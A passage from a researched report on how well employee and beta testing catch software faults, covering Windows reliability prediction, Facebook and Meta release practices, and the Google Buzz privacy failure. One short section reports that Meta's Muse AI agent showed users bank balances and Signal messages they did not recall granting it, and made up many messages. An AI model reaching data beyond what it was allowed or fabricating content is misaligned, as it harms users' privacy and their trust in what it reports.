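Part of the gain may also have come from limiting the predictions to buyers whose machines were easier to predict. The team had no proper pre-release counterpart for machines with Windows pre-installed, so it removed them from both the testers' and the buyers' samples. The improved predictions therefore apply only to buyers who had installed Windows some other way. The Vista results do not depend on this exclusion. For Vista, the team matched machines only on the number of applications and the running time, and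 the error fell from 49 to 22 per cent for application crashes and from 51 to 13 per cent for hangs.

### Groups with no testers in them

Reweighting can adjust for having too few testers of a certain kind, but it needs at least some. Suppose that 20 per cent of buyers are heavy users, 70 per cent are light users, and the other 10 per cent live in a region with its own software, where Windows fails *r* times per 100 hours. The true average is

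0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × *r* = 1.3 + 0.1*r*.

If *r* is 1, the average is 1.4. If *r* is 10, it is 2.3. A group's weight is its share of buyers divided by its share of testers, so if no tester comes from that region, its weight is 0.1 / 0, which is undefined. In the third step, this means the team has no machine to count again. It can drop the region and average the remaining 90 per cent, which gives 1.3 / 0.9, or about 1.44. This result is the same for any *r*, because the testers' data would be the same whether the region had no trouble or constant trouble.

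A few testers from a region are much better than none, but a prediction that relies on so few is unstable. If one tester in 1,000 came from the region, the team would have to count that tester's machine about 111 times to represent 10 per cent of buyers. One faulty memory chip in it could change the prediction for the whole world.

Missing a group of users among the testers does more harm to finding defects than to predicting failure rates. An analyst who knows the group is missing can at least widen the margin of error, but a developer can't fix a crash that no tester has had. In the exposure formula, a share *e* of zero stays zero however many people test. Facebook later had this problem when few of its employees carried Android phones.

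People who give up on a product are also missing from the data. Xue and colleagues counted only machines with 15 days of use, so someone whose display driver failed on the first day and who went back to the old system would not have been counted. The researchers acknowledge that they probably under-counted people with bad first experiences.

### Microsoft's own staff

Data from Microsoft's employees was harder to correct than data from its beta testers. Xue and colleagues say they had evidence that reweighting was not effective for the company's self-hosting staff, though they give no figures. They believed the cause was standard equipment; the whole Windows organisation, for instance, used one antivirus product. Antivirus programs work deep inside the operating system and can easily crash it, so customers with other brands could have failures that nobody on the Windows team would see. Reweighting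 can't correct for this because it only changes how much each machine in the sample counts, and none of the team's machines ran another brand.

In an earlier paper from the team, *Reliability Assessment of Mass-Market Software* (2008), Li, Ni and colleagues compared Microsoft's internal machines with outside ones on pre-release versions of Vista and its first service pack. Usage differed by a factor of two to four, and measured reliability by a factor of two to three. Both groups were running unfinished software, so these figures leave out any differences between outside testers and buyers, which could make the overall gap between internal machines and buyers' machines larger or smaller.

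The engineers' machines were good for tracking change because so little about them varied. If the same 2,000 people with the same equipment have half as many crashes on a new version, it is probably better than the last one. That uniformity also made the machines a poor guide to how often customers' machines would crash.

### Testers at ESET and Mozilla

Beta testers sometimes resemble customers. Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues (2018), in *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users*, studied people who installed Windows security software from ESET, a company with over 100 million users. ESET let anyone download the beta rather than selecting testers. After removing duplicate records and installations from ESET's own network, the researchers had data on 77,028 beta testers' devices and 499,142 standard users' devices. In a voluntary questionnaire at the end of the installation,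 5,514 of the testers and 24,084 of the standard users gave personal details.

Testers and standard users had nearly the same computers. About 35 per cent in each group ran 32-bit Windows, and processor speed and memory differed only slightly. The machines fell into 116 combinations of processor class, memory, 32-bit or 64-bit system and Windows version, and only 52 standard users, or 0.01 per cent, had a combination that no tester had. More of the testers were in the lowest classes for speed and memory, although people often assume that enthusiasts have better hardware. The two groups also reported having equally private data on their computers.

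The testers did not differ greatly from the buyers. They were younger on average (33, compared with 36), and more of them were men. They rated their own skill higher (4.5 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2), and they were more likely to be IT technicians and to have a recent version of Windows.

Geography was the exception. Iran accounted for 16 per cent of standard users but 3 per cent of testers, and the United States for 10 per cent of standard users but 2 per cent of testers. Mexico supplied more testers than any other country but was not among the top 15 countries for standard users. The study covered only English-language installations, so it missed customers who preferred another language, and the real distribution by country may be quite different.

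Stavova and colleagues conclude that ESET's testers represented its users reasonably well, and that a large international company can manage without selecting testers if it checks afterwards how they differ from users. They advise smaller firms to select testers more carefully. Their evidence describes the testers and their machines but includes no failure rates. The Windows 7 predictions were badly wrong even though the testers' use of applications differed from the buyers' by only a few percentage points, so a close match on recorded characteristics is somewhat reassuring but does not prove that testers will encounter the same defects as users. Because the researchers excluded ESET's own offices, their conclusion does not cover its staff.

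The volunteers who tested Mozilla's Firefox browser were much less typical. Over 30,000 people, about 7 per cent of those using the Firefox 4 beta, answered a survey described in Mozilla's *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?* (2010). Of these, 96 per cent were men, more than 75 per cent were under 35, and 71 per cent rated their technical skill as advanced. Mozilla called the sample "far from representative" and asked its testers to recruit their friends. Three weeks later, *Visualizing Firefox 4 Beta Usage* (2010) reported that the sample had grown twenty-fold and was still not representative, as the example with 60 per cent heavy users suggests.

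### What an average can hide

An average over all testers can hide a problem even when the testers are a good cross-section. In 2018, Microsoft compared two designs for the setup screens on new Windows computers, one blue and one lighter. Niculescu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Inclusive Software Engineering Through A/B Testing*, report that about 300 paid participants tried mock-ups, half of them with each design. Overall, the designs did equally well at persuading people to sign up for Microsoft's services. But with the light design, women were 18 per cent more likely to accept the OneDrive storage service and men were 21 per cent less likely, and the two effects cancelled out.

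Microsoft noticed only because half the participants happened to be women. According to the paper, the blue design would probably just have looked better in a sample with the smaller proportion of women usual in computing studies. The sample was small for comparing subgroups, and the differences were of borderline statistical significance, so the result is better as an illustration than as a finding about women and men.

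Microsoft runs such experiments on its staff or on Windows Insiders, the volunteers who use pre-release versions, before it tries them on ordinary customers. The Insiders' gender balance was still far from that of the general population, so the team enlarged the whole sample until its smallest important group was large enough. If an experiment needs 1,000 women and women are 10 per cent of the volunteers, it needs 10,000 volunteers, compared with 2,000 if the split were even. The team found it impractical to seek out particular groups, because correcting one imbalance tended to create another and because it often did not know which group someone belonged to until after the experiment. It also could not check whether the women who volunteered were typical of those who had not.

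### Estimating what testers have not found

All of these comparisons need data about the buyers, which a firm does not have until it has released something similar. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes an estimate that needs only the testers' reports. If testers have encountered defects *n* times in total, and *s* of those defects appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next defect they encounter is one nobody has seen is at most *s*/*n*.

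Suppose telemetry records 2,000 encounters with 140 different defects, and 30 of the 140 appear only once. Then *s*/*n* is 30/2,000, or 1.5 per cent. Under the paper's method, this is an estimate that at most about 1.5 per cent of users will meet an undiscovered defect if the firm releases the product now. If 300 defects had appeared only once among the 2,000 encounters, the figure would be 15 per cent, and the firm would have good reason to keep testing.

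The estimate works by treating each of the 2,000 encounters as if it had come last. For 30 of them, the defect does not appear among the other 1,999, so 1.5 per cent of the encounters would have been new discoveries. The next real encounter follows 2,000 earlier ones instead of 1,999, so its chance of being new is very slightly lower on average, and the estimate errs on the high side. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimator in 1953 and credited it to Turing. The new paper's contribution is to apply it to the decision to release software.

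The "upper bound" can easily be too low in a single test, although it was too high on average in tests on simulated users and defects, as the authors had predicted. With 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, it reached or exceeded the true figure in only 53 per cent of the simulations. With 100 encounters, that rose to 89 per cent. The estimate also counts each encounter as one user. Somebody who runs into ten defects has ten chances of meeting a new one, so the share of users affected could be higher than *s*/*n*, while customers who never meet any defect would lower it.

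The calculation assumes that the encounters are a random sample of those that customers will have, but staff encounters are not. Suppose that every employee runs the same antivirus product, and that a new version of the firm's program crashes on machines with a rival antivirus product, which 10 per cent of customers use. No employee will see that crash. As testing goes on and employees meet the remaining defects again, *s*/*n* can fall to zero even though one customer in ten will lose work to the crash. A low value from staff testing therefore shows only that the next employee is unlikely to meet a new defect.

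Identical equipment also distorts the count. A defect that depends on the company's standard laptop will affect hundreds of employees, so it will rarely be reported only once, and *s*/*n* will be misleadingly low. But if employees don't report faults that they think a colleague has already reported, most defects will have a single report however many people encountered them, and *s*/*n* will be far too high. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatic telemetry for this reason, since it counts every crash.

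## Facebook's mobile apps and the employee stage of a release

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, used telemetry and staff reports to find faults in its mobile apps. *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook* (Rossi, Shibley and colleagues, 2016) describes the process, using company data from 2009 to May 2016. By then, over a billion people used the apps every day.

Defects in a phone app are harder to fix after release than defects in a website. If a change broke the website, Facebook could restore the previous version on its own servers. A corrected iPhone app had to pass Apple's review, and then each user decided when to install it. Facebook could turn a feature off remotely with a tool called Gatekeeper, but only if developers had put that feature behind a Gatekeeper switch.

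### One release, step by step

Developers added finished changes to a shared copy of the code, the master branch. Every other Sunday at 6 p.m., a team of fewer than ten release engineers copied it to make a release branch for the next iPhone version. New work continued in the master branch, and the release branch received only selected fixes and improvements.

The team spent the next five days stabilising the release branch. Employees got a new build three times a day to use on their own phones. A developer who fixed a fault put the fix into the master branch and then had to persuade the release engineers to copy it to the release branch. The engineers were likely to refuse a fix that depended on more than about five other changes or significantly altered a core part such as networking. They accepted cosmetic improvements only in the first two or three days.

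A three-day "soak" followed, in which the team accepted only fixes for faults serious enough to stop the launch. Windows NT's programmers had learned that fixes often cause further bugs, and a soak gives people time to find those bugs. Facebook sent the app to Apple on the second Monday. The company had postponed a release only once in the previous nine months, because its engineers could usually repair or remove faulty code.

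The Android version went through the same steps in one week. Facebook then released it to 20, 50 and finally 100 per cent of users over three days, checking its stability after each increase. Several tens of thousands of alpha testers outside the company had already been receiving a daily build of the master branch, which the release engineers had not yet stabilised. About 3 million outside beta testers had been receiving a daily build of the release branch.

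### How staff reported faults

An employee who noticed a fault could shake the phone to open a report form. A bot turned each report into a task in the database that the release engineers worked from, so the employee didn't need to know which of more than 1,500 mobile developers to tell. Easy reporting makes people less likely to keep quiet because they assume a colleague has reported the fault, but it can also bury an important report among thousands of others, as Microsoft found in 2018.

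Customers could also report problems by shaking their phones, but many sent trivial complaints, feature requests or what Rossi and colleagues call "junk". The bot therefore created a task from customers' reports only when enough people had described the same problem. The paper does not give the threshold.

The app sent details of each crash to Facebook automatically, so nobody had to file a report. If a crash became common enough, a bot marked it as a reason to stop the launch. Other software compared the crash with recent code changes and notified the developer who had probably caused it. Employees' reports were therefore most useful for faults that left the app running, such as a missing button.

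Meta later named the feature RageShake. According to *Meta App Quality at Scale* (Chhay, Dirrenberger and Bordoloi, 2024), machine-learning software now sorts reports by symptom, such as "No audio in Reels". It distinguishes broken features from those that work as designed but not as the user would like. Meta expects all employees to use prerelease versions of the apps they work on, and to report and fix bugs. Chhay and colleagues consider telemetry more precise than users' reports, and fall back on the reports for parts of the app that telemetry does not cover well.

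### Too few Android phones

Facebook's employees tended to use iPhones, so dogfooding covered the iPhone app far better than the Android app. Rossi and colleagues call this "particularly problematic" because Android runs on a wide variety of hardware. They report that Facebook therefore relied more on alpha and beta testers for Android, but they do not say how many employees used each kind of phone.

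The table shows the exposure formula's results for a fault that affects one Android user in 100,000, assuming that 2,000 employees used Android and that there were 30,000 alpha testers.

| Group | Chance that at least one person meets the fault | Average number who meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 employees | about 2% | 0.02 |
| 30,000 alpha testers | about 26% | 0.3 |
| 3 million beta testers | over 99.9% | 30 |

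If the fault causes a crash, telemetry will record it for about 30 beta testers. If it only hides a button, Facebook has to rely on testers' reports. If a tenth of the 30 report it, Facebook will receive three reports, which is too few to create a task if one requires ten. A single employee's report would have created a task, but probably no employee would have encountered the fault. Outside testers could make up for the shortage of Android phones among staff, but Facebook was less likely to act on each of their reports.

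### Was dogfooding critical to quality?

Rossi and colleagues claim their data show that dogfooding and feedback from alpha and beta users are "critical to maintaining release quality", but the data support a weaker claim. Other researchers still repeat the stronger claim. For example, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on testing applications of language models, cites it as something the Facebook study documented.

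Each release since 2012 had at most one critical issue, meaning a fault in the released app that someone judged to need immediate attention. The number stayed that low while Facebook grew from fewer than 100 mobile developers to over 1,500. But employee use was only one of several checks. Facebook also required code review, ran automated tests on thousands of computers, kept a laboratory of real phones and used about 100 contracted testers. To explain why critical issues were rare, Rossi and colleagues cite testing in general and the meetings Facebook held after each one to prevent a repeat. They do not report how many launch-stopping faults employees found, or how many of those the other checks would have missed.

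The paper also reports that alpha versions of the Android app crashed about ten times as often as the versions Facebook released to everyone. The rate fell sharply between alpha and beta, and the occasional spikes in the beta versions did not recur in the released ones. This is good evidence that the code improved before most customers got it. However, the alpha and beta users in this comparison were outside users, not employees. Alpha testers may also have used their phones differently from ordinary customers, as Windows 7's testers did, and the paper does not correct for this.

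The iPhone and Android apps provide the closest thing to a comparison of more and less dogfooding. Fewer employees had Android phones, yet the Android app still had no more than one critical issue per release. Less serious issues were somewhat more common on Android than on the iPhone. For each increase of 10,000 code changes a month, Android gained about 12 low-priority and 3 medium-priority issues, while the iPhone gained about 10 and 2.6. Rossi and colleagues suggest that the variety of Android hardware may explain the difference. The smaller number of employees with Android phones could also have contributed, but the figures can't separate the two effects.

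Three of the six authors, including Rossi, worked at Facebook and had some interest in showing its methods in a good light, but they had records that outsiders could not have obtained. To test their claim, the company could have withheld staff builds from a few releases chosen at random, or recorded who first found each launch-blocking fault. It is reasonable to believe that dogfooding helped, but without such data nobody can say by how much.

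### The website

Employees also got new versions of the website first, but they had much less time to find faults. *Development and Deployment at Facebook* (Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, 2013) describes a weekly release that became the employees' default version on Sunday afternoon and went out on Tuesday afternoon. It went first to internal servers, where engineers tested their own changes a final time, then to a few thousand machines serving a small share of users, and finally to every server.

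Feitelson and colleagues thought it helpful that every employee was also a tester, because the number of testers grew with the number of code changes. But hiring more people like the existing staff does little to make the testers more varied. They also noted that employees used Facebook more intensively than most people, which produced a "continuous tension" between what engineers knew from their own use and what they learned by studying everyone else's. An engineer with hundreds of friends and a busy feed may quickly notice that the feed is slow, but will seldom see the site as a new member with no friends does. Some faults are hard for anyone to see. Feitelson and colleagues give the example of a small bug that puts some stories too high in the feed, which is hard to spot because the feed looks much like one that works.

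By April 2017 Facebook was releasing tens to hundreds of changes every few hours. Facebook said that year that each batch went to employees, then to 2 per cent of users, then to everyone. Automatic alerts could block a batch at the employee stage, and there was an emergency stop button. Fortune (2017) reported that a built-in delay gave employees time to notice faults such as a disappearing tab. At the 2 per cent stage, Facebook looked especially for unusual cases that its tests and employees might have missed. The whole process took a few hours, so employees would probably not have caught a fault that appeared only after a day's use. Facebook could accept that risk more easily on the web, where it could withdraw a bad change quickly.

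### Simulated users

Meta later built simulated users who behave differently from its staff. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) describes the Test Universe, where over 80,000 of them post, comment and message one another on Meta's real systems but in isolation from real users. Each has a persona that sets how often it does each of these. An employee can take over one of the accounts and see Facebook as, for example, a frequent seller of second-hand goods would. About 21,000 employees had done this by August 2023. This is testing rather than dogfooding, because the employee is not using Facebook for anything that matters to them.

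Employees got tired of looking at random content, so Meta let them choose topics that interested them. This made them more willing to use the accounts, but probably also made the accounts more like their personal ones.

The paper's main experiment used a program named Sapienz, not employees. Sapienz explores an app by repeatedly finding what it can tap or scroll on the screen and choosing an action. Alshahwan and colleagues ran it on ten alpha builds of each of five apps, once with accounts that had a simulated history and once with empty accounts. The accounts with a history exposed 560 different crashes, 115 per cent more than the 260 exposed by the empty ones. Facebook for Android accounted for 266 of the 300 extra crashes. In the other four apps combined, the accounts with a history exposed 174 crashes and the empty ones 140, a difference of about 24 per cent.

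The empty accounts still reached some parts of the apps that the accounts with a history missed, including the screens that guide new users after they sign up. Employees who joined Facebook years ago will rarely see those screens either. But over the ten builds, the empty accounts revealed no crashes that the others didn't.

Simulated users could therefore fill some of the gaps in employees' experience, but the study compared them only with empty accounts, so it doesn't show that they find more than employees do. It also counted only crashes. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) says that Meta has since extended the kinds of failure Sapienz can detect. A program still needs a rule for telling a fault from normal behaviour, though, whereas an employee can object to something that nobody thought to write a rule for.

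### Employee testing at Meta since 2025

Meta has published little about employee testing since 2025. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) lists "in-house user testing" among the checks on code before release. A similar list in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) includes peer review, automated testing and staged rollout, but not in-house use. The omission is weak evidence that Meta's practice has changed, since the paper is about code review and the staged rollout may still begin with employees.

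Muse is Meta's AI agent that runs errands for consumers. Meta began testing its phone-calling feature on employees in August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse’s phone calls?* After the public launch in September, Meta turned on another feature, which passed some calls to human contractors, for half of its staff. Employees objected that the contractors might hear private information. The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* reports that a vice-president admitted that starting without proper disclosure "was a miss", and that Meta withdrew the feature. Employees had reported the problem and Meta had acted on it before offering the feature to customers.

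Employees reported other faults after customers had the app. According to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts from after the launch, many of them in a group where staff report problems to Muse's developers. One employee had received balances for bank accounts he had never shared with Muse. Another got a reminder about a message in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she did not recall giving Muse access to it. Meta called the cases isolated and said that the model had made up many of the messages, a problem the company said it had already dealt with. The posts do not show what employees had found before the launch.

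When Reuters tried to reproduce the Signal problem with outside experts, Muse read the messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop but not on an iPhone. If Meta's employees still prefer iPhones, fewer would have seen this problem on their phones. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA* (2026) reports that Meta told Ars Technica its employees use different versions of Muse from the public's. Customers may therefore never have encountered some of the faults that employees reported, and may have encountered others that no employee could have seen.

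## Google Buzz and the privacy failure that 20,000 employees did not flag

Meta's employees objected to Muse's phone calls because their own private information was at stake. About 20,000 Google employees tested Buzz, a social network, before Google added it to Gmail on 9 February 2010, and they apparently saw no such danger. Within a day of the launch, customers were complaining that Buzz revealed to other people whom they emailed most.

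People could use Buzz to share updates, links, photos and videos, much as they did on Facebook. A social network is of little use to new users with nobody to follow, and Google wanted to spare them the work of finding people one by one. Gmail already had a record of whom each user emailed, so Google used it to connect users.

### How email contacts became a public list

A week after the launch, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research centre in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, to investigate. EPIC's *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* describes what happened to a Gmail user:

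1. On signing in, the user saw an announcement with two buttons, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". Buzz became active whichever one they pressed.
2. Buzz filled the user's list of people to follow with the contacts they emailed and chatted with most.
3. When the user first tried to post something, a screen told them that they would have a profile showing their name, their photo, the people they followed and the people who followed them.
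4. Once they had created the profile, anyone could see both lists. To hide them, the user had to click through several links and untick a box.

Google disclosed the second step on its page about Buzz, where it promised that users would "automatically follow the people you email and chat with most". But the profile screen did not mention email, so a user who had not read that page could not tell that publishing the list meant publishing part of their address book. Anyone who knew how Buzz chose the names could tell from a profile whom its owner emailed and chatted with most.

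The FTC later alleged, more narrowly, that Google had enrolled some people in certain Buzz features even though they had pressed "Nah". It also alleged that the "Turn Off Buzz" option did not fully remove people from the network.

The best-known complaint came from a woman who blogged under the name Harriet Jacobs. She used Gmail mainly to write to her boyfriend and her mother, and her third most frequent contact was her abusive ex-husband. Buzz gave her frequent contacts, including him, access to the comments she had written in Google Reader, a program for following websites. She had usually shared those comments with her boyfriend, from whom she had no reason to hide her location or workplace.

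Don Cruise, a Texas lawyer quoted by EPIC, warned colleagues and journalists that Buzz might reveal who had contacted them in confidence. The writer Evgeny Morozov feared for activists under authoritarian governments, because many of them correspond with foreign organisations. He pointed out that Iran had once used membership of an American academic mailing list as evidence of spying. Google received thousands of complaints, according to the FTC, and the contacts exposed included former spouses, students, employers and competitors. A summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, *FTC Announces Settlement with Google over Buzz Social Network Privacy Concerns*, also lists children and the patients of mental health professionals.

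### Google's admission and the settlement

Google changed Buzz twice in its first four days. On 11 February it moved the option to hide the lists onto the screen where people created their profiles, but the lists were still shown by default. On 13 February it replaced automatic following with suggestions that users had to approve.

The product manager, Todd Jackson, told the BBC that many users were "rightfully upset", according to ITPro's *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt*. He admitted that Google had tested Buzz only internally, without its Trusted Testers, a network of employees' friends and family. CMSWire's *The Buzz Nightmare* reported that these testers usually tried new products and gave their opinions before Google considered a beta version. According to MediaPost's *Google's Buzz Wearing Off*, Jackson also told The Wall Street Journal that the number of uncomfortable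 users showed that employee testing had been insufficient. The chief executive, Eric Schmidt, conceded that Google had explained Buzz badly, but insisted that "nobody's personal information was disclosed".

In March 2011 the FTC alleged that Google had broken a promise in its privacy policy to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose. It also accused Google of misleading people about whether they could decline Buzz and about what would become public. Google settled without admitting that the allegations were true, so no court ruled on them.

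The FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) sets out the settlement terms. Google had to stop misrepresenting how it protected personal information. It had to get users' express consent before sharing their information in ways that contradicted what it had told them when collecting it. It also had to set up a privacy programme covering all its products, with an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. One commissioner, Thomas Rosch, voted for the settlement but had doubts about the consent rule because it demanded more than Google had promised its users. He wondered whether Google had accepted the rule in the hope that the FTC would later impose it on competitors.

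The FTC gave the settlement final approval on 24 October 2011, ten days after Google announced that it would shut Buzz down, according to WJLTA's *FTC Settlement Over Google Buzz’s Privacy Violations Gets Stamp of Approval* (2011). Google also set aside $8.5 million for privacy education to settle a lawsuit by users, according to Privacy International's *FTC consent decree and Google's Buzz social media integration*. It later paid $22.5 million over an alleged breach of the FTC order involving Apple's Safari browser, according to Larose's *'Fair, Adequate And Reasonable'*.

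### Why the employees may have seen nothing wrong

Google told MIT Technology Review that its test with 20,000 employees had found no problems, according to the magazine's *A Steady Buzz of Changes*. A shortage of testers cannot explain this. Suppose that only one Gmail user in 1,000 had a frequent contact whom it would be harmful to reveal. If employees were typical users, about 20 of them would have had such a contact, and the chance that none did would be

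(1 − 0.001)^20,000 ≈ 0.000000002,

or about two in a billion. Either the employees' lists were not typical, or the lists did no harm during the test. Both are plausible, though they are inferences and no one at Google has confirmed them.

Google employees write to their colleagues all day, so if they tried Buzz on their work accounts, it would have chosen other Google employees for them to follow, and those names would have surprised nobody. On a personal account, the same code could produce a list that revealed a psychiatrist or a former husband.

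The test was also closed to outsiders. An employee with an abusive ex-husband could have used Buzz every day without his following her, because he would not get it until it launched to everyone who used Gmail. To object before then, she would have had to imagine what he would be able to see. Of the four conditions for internal use to stop a defect, exposure was therefore only partly met, since employees used the software but encountered hardly any of the harm, and recognition depended on someone foreseeing it.

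Andrew McLaughlin's case supports this explanation. He had left his job as Google's head of global public policy to work on internet policy at the White House. The Laboratorium's *More Proof That Google Buzz Is Unusably Dangerous to Your Privacy* (2010) describes how Buzz made his contacts public and showed that he corresponded with many Google employees. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog then requested his emails and questioned his independence from the company. A list full of Google employees would have told people nothing while he worked there, but it became embarrassing because he had changed jobs, and his knowledge of the company did not protect him.

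Lauren Weinstein, a privacy campaigner, suggested another reason in PRIVACY Forum's *The Google Buzz Launch* (2010). Google's staff shared information with one another so freely that they may have forgotten that most people keep the parts of their lives separate. Weinstein had no inside information and said he was speculating. The journalist Nicholas Carlson suspected the same and told Google's developers that "the rest of the world is NOT like you".

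Employees would also have had trouble seeing automatic following as a fault, because it worked as Google intended. Complaining about a feature that the company was about to advertise would have meant questioning a decision, not reporting an obvious mistake such as a crash. The fault in the "Nah" button was easier to recognize, since anyone who pressed it and then found Buzz running would know that something was wrong. But people who have agreed to try a new product have little reason to decline it, so few employees may have pressed the button. A tester working through every button on the screen could have checked it in a minute.

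The Trusted Testers might not have prevented the failure. Friends and relatives do a wider range of jobs than Google's staff, and a therapist among them might have been alarmed to find patients on her list, but only if Buzz had included contacts who did not yet have access to it. Outsiders may also have seen Buzz before the launch. An article by CNET's Tom Krazit, which Tech Support News reposted as *What Google needs to learn from Buzz backlash* (2010), cites an unnamed source who said that Google had shown it to members of the public in its usability laboratory. If so, they either did not notice the danger, were not asked about privacy or failed to persuade the developers.

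Usability sessions are poorly suited to finding this kind of problem. Dana Chisnell, a usability consultant, told MIT Technology Review that these sessions mostly examine mechanical tasks, such as whether people can work out how to add a friend. Buzz made that task easier than ever by doing it for them. Chisnell thought social network designers also needed to work out what each feature would lead to.

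### Did anyone object before the launch?

Another explanation is that employees did see the danger and their managers overruled them. Google had a motive to do so. Yahoo had added a very similar network to its email service more than a year earlier, but people had to choose to join, and most ignored it. Joseph Bonneau, a Cambridge researcher, told MIT Technology Review that prominent privacy warnings would have put people off Buzz, and that social networks have strong incentives to bury their privacy settings.

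The available evidence points the other way, though it isn't strong. *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says* (Boulton, 2010) reports that Bradley Horowitz, the vice-president in charge of Buzz, said Google had not anticipated the anger. A Google employee told a columnist whose article appeared on TahawulTech that they had been totally unprepared for it. The speed of the changes also suggests that Google had no answer ready. But Horowitz had good reason to describe the failure as an oversight rather than a deliberate risk, and the employee may not have known about other people's objections.

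Google employed specialists in privacy and free expression who could have objected. Rebecca MacKinnon, an expert on internet freedom who had worked with the company, argued in CITP's *Google Buzzkill* (2010) that the Buzz team had either failed to consult them or been allowed to ignore them. She thought the first more likely, but admitted she might be biased in Google's favour.

Employees spoke up after the launch. Krazit reports that Buzz dominated that Friday's staff meeting, where people expressed "strong feelings", and that this led to the changes Google made over the weekend. So employees had a way to object, and their managers listened, at least once newspapers were covering the story. Nobody has produced a warning from before the launch. One may exist, since internal messages rarely become public, but the most likely explanation is that most employees did not recognise the problem.

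Bonneau wanted companies to have privacy reviewers, separate from the engineers, examine features before release. The FTC order similarly required Google to put named employees in charge of privacy and to look for foreseeable risks in new products. A reviewer can consider who might be on a user's contact list without having a dangerous contact of their own.

### Other faults that insiders overlook

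Privacy aside, the profile screen in Buzz was confusing because it made sense only to people who already knew where the list of names came from. Employees who had tested Buzz for a while probably knew. People who know a product well tend to fill in missing instructions without noticing. Microsoft's Exchange team, for example, could run a mail server that baffled its customers.

Developers still rely on their own use of a product, mostly because it is quick. *User Feedback in Continuous Software Engineering* (Tkalich, Klotins and colleagues, 2024) reports on 21 interviews, held in late 2022, about 13 products from companies with offices in Norway. In seven of the 13 cases, team members acted as test users, which they described as useful and cheap because they did not have to recruit anyone. It worked best when the person who found a fault could also fix it. The technical lead of an online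 bank described a developer using the bank's app and thinking, "Oh, here is a bug, I can fix it tomorrow."

Some of the developers had the same needs as their customers. The product manager of a calculation tool for construction engineers had worked as an engineer on construction projects, so he "had an idea" of how he wanted the tool to be. Developers without that experience may use the tool every day and never try the calculation that a construction engineer needs.

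Tkalich and colleagues class this practice as convenience sampling, which means picking the people who are easiest to reach. They warn that the results can be biased and may not apply to other users. The researchers asked interviewees what they thought of their own methods and did not count defects, so the interviews cannot show how many faults developers found or missed this way.

The researchers suggest that the practice may suit products for the general public, because a developer's view of a journey planner may be much like anyone else's. Their own cases fit this only loosely. Teams tested their own product in four of the six cases aimed at the general public and in three of the seven aimed at specialists, a difference that could easily be chance. Buzz is also a reason for caution. Gmail was for the general public, and Google's employees probably used email much as other people did, but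 they wrote to different kinds of people than some customers did, and the harm depended on whom a user wrote to.

Six of the teams turned to friends, relatives or colleagues, as Google did with its Trusted Testers. A developer of the journey planner showed a new function to his 14-year-old daughter to see if it was understandable. She could tell him if a screen was confusing, but probably not whether it suited a blind passenger or someone travelling with a wheelchair.

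Customers who try a new version early can also mislead a firm. At the bank, most beta users liked a new layout for the main page, but many core customers disliked it when they got it. The team persuaded management to keep the layout because it was better for business, and satisfaction later recovered, which suggests that part of the complaint was about having to relearn a familiar page. Developers who have worked on a new layout for months are used to it, so they will find it hard to notice how annoying the change is.

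One team building software for public servants who process cases had some of its members visit them at work instead, about five times over two weeks and for a few hours each time. The visitors found that people in different places worked differently. They also got to know the public servants, which made it easier to ask for their opinions later.

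## Two faulty updates: Windows 10 in 2018 and CrowdStrike in 2024

Google's employees apparently did not recognise the fault in Buzz, but volunteers testing an update to Windows 10 in 2018 reported that it had deleted their files. Microsoft released the update anyway. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft and CrowdStrike both routinely had their staff run new versions before customers did, but CrowdStrike's update had skipped that stage.

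### The Windows 10 rings

Microsoft's *Frequency and predictability of builds for Windows Insiders* (2015) describes how a new build of Windows 10 went first to an internal ring called Canary and then to a second internal ring, OSG, with thousands of Microsoft employees using it along the way. Canary probably got two or three times as many builds as OSG, because Microsoft held back those in which Canary's users hit problems. If so, between half and two-thirds of builds never got past Canary. Few firms have published any figure for how often internal use stops a build.

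Builds that passed went to the outside volunteers, the Windows Insiders. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Insider Channels* (2020), Insiders chose between a Fast ring, for people who wanted new builds soonest and could tolerate flaws, and a Slow ring, for those who preferred to wait for more stable builds. A third ring, Release Preview, was the last stage before public release. It was meant to test the upgrade from the previous finished version of Windows to the new one, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft prepares 'rerelease' of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update*. Microsoft replaced the rings with "channels" in 2020.

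Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) describes an "aggressive" culture of self-hosting in the Windows teams. The update went to Insiders and then to "seekers", ordinary customers who went looking for it. Microsoft then offered it gradually to other machines, holding it back from any that seemed likely to have trouble based on its data. It supported over 700 million Windows 10 devices, with 16 million combinations of hardware and drivers.

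Microsoft had also laid off or reassigned many of its dedicated testers in 2014 and given more of their work to the developers, according to an article quoted in the forum thread *Good article on the root of Windows quality problems*. The Insiders did a lot of informal testing as well, but they were not experts.

### How the update deleted files

Windows keeps a user's files in standard folders such as Documents and Pictures, normally on the C drive. A user can redirect one of these folders to another location, and Windows then uses the new location instead. The old folder may remain, with files still in it.

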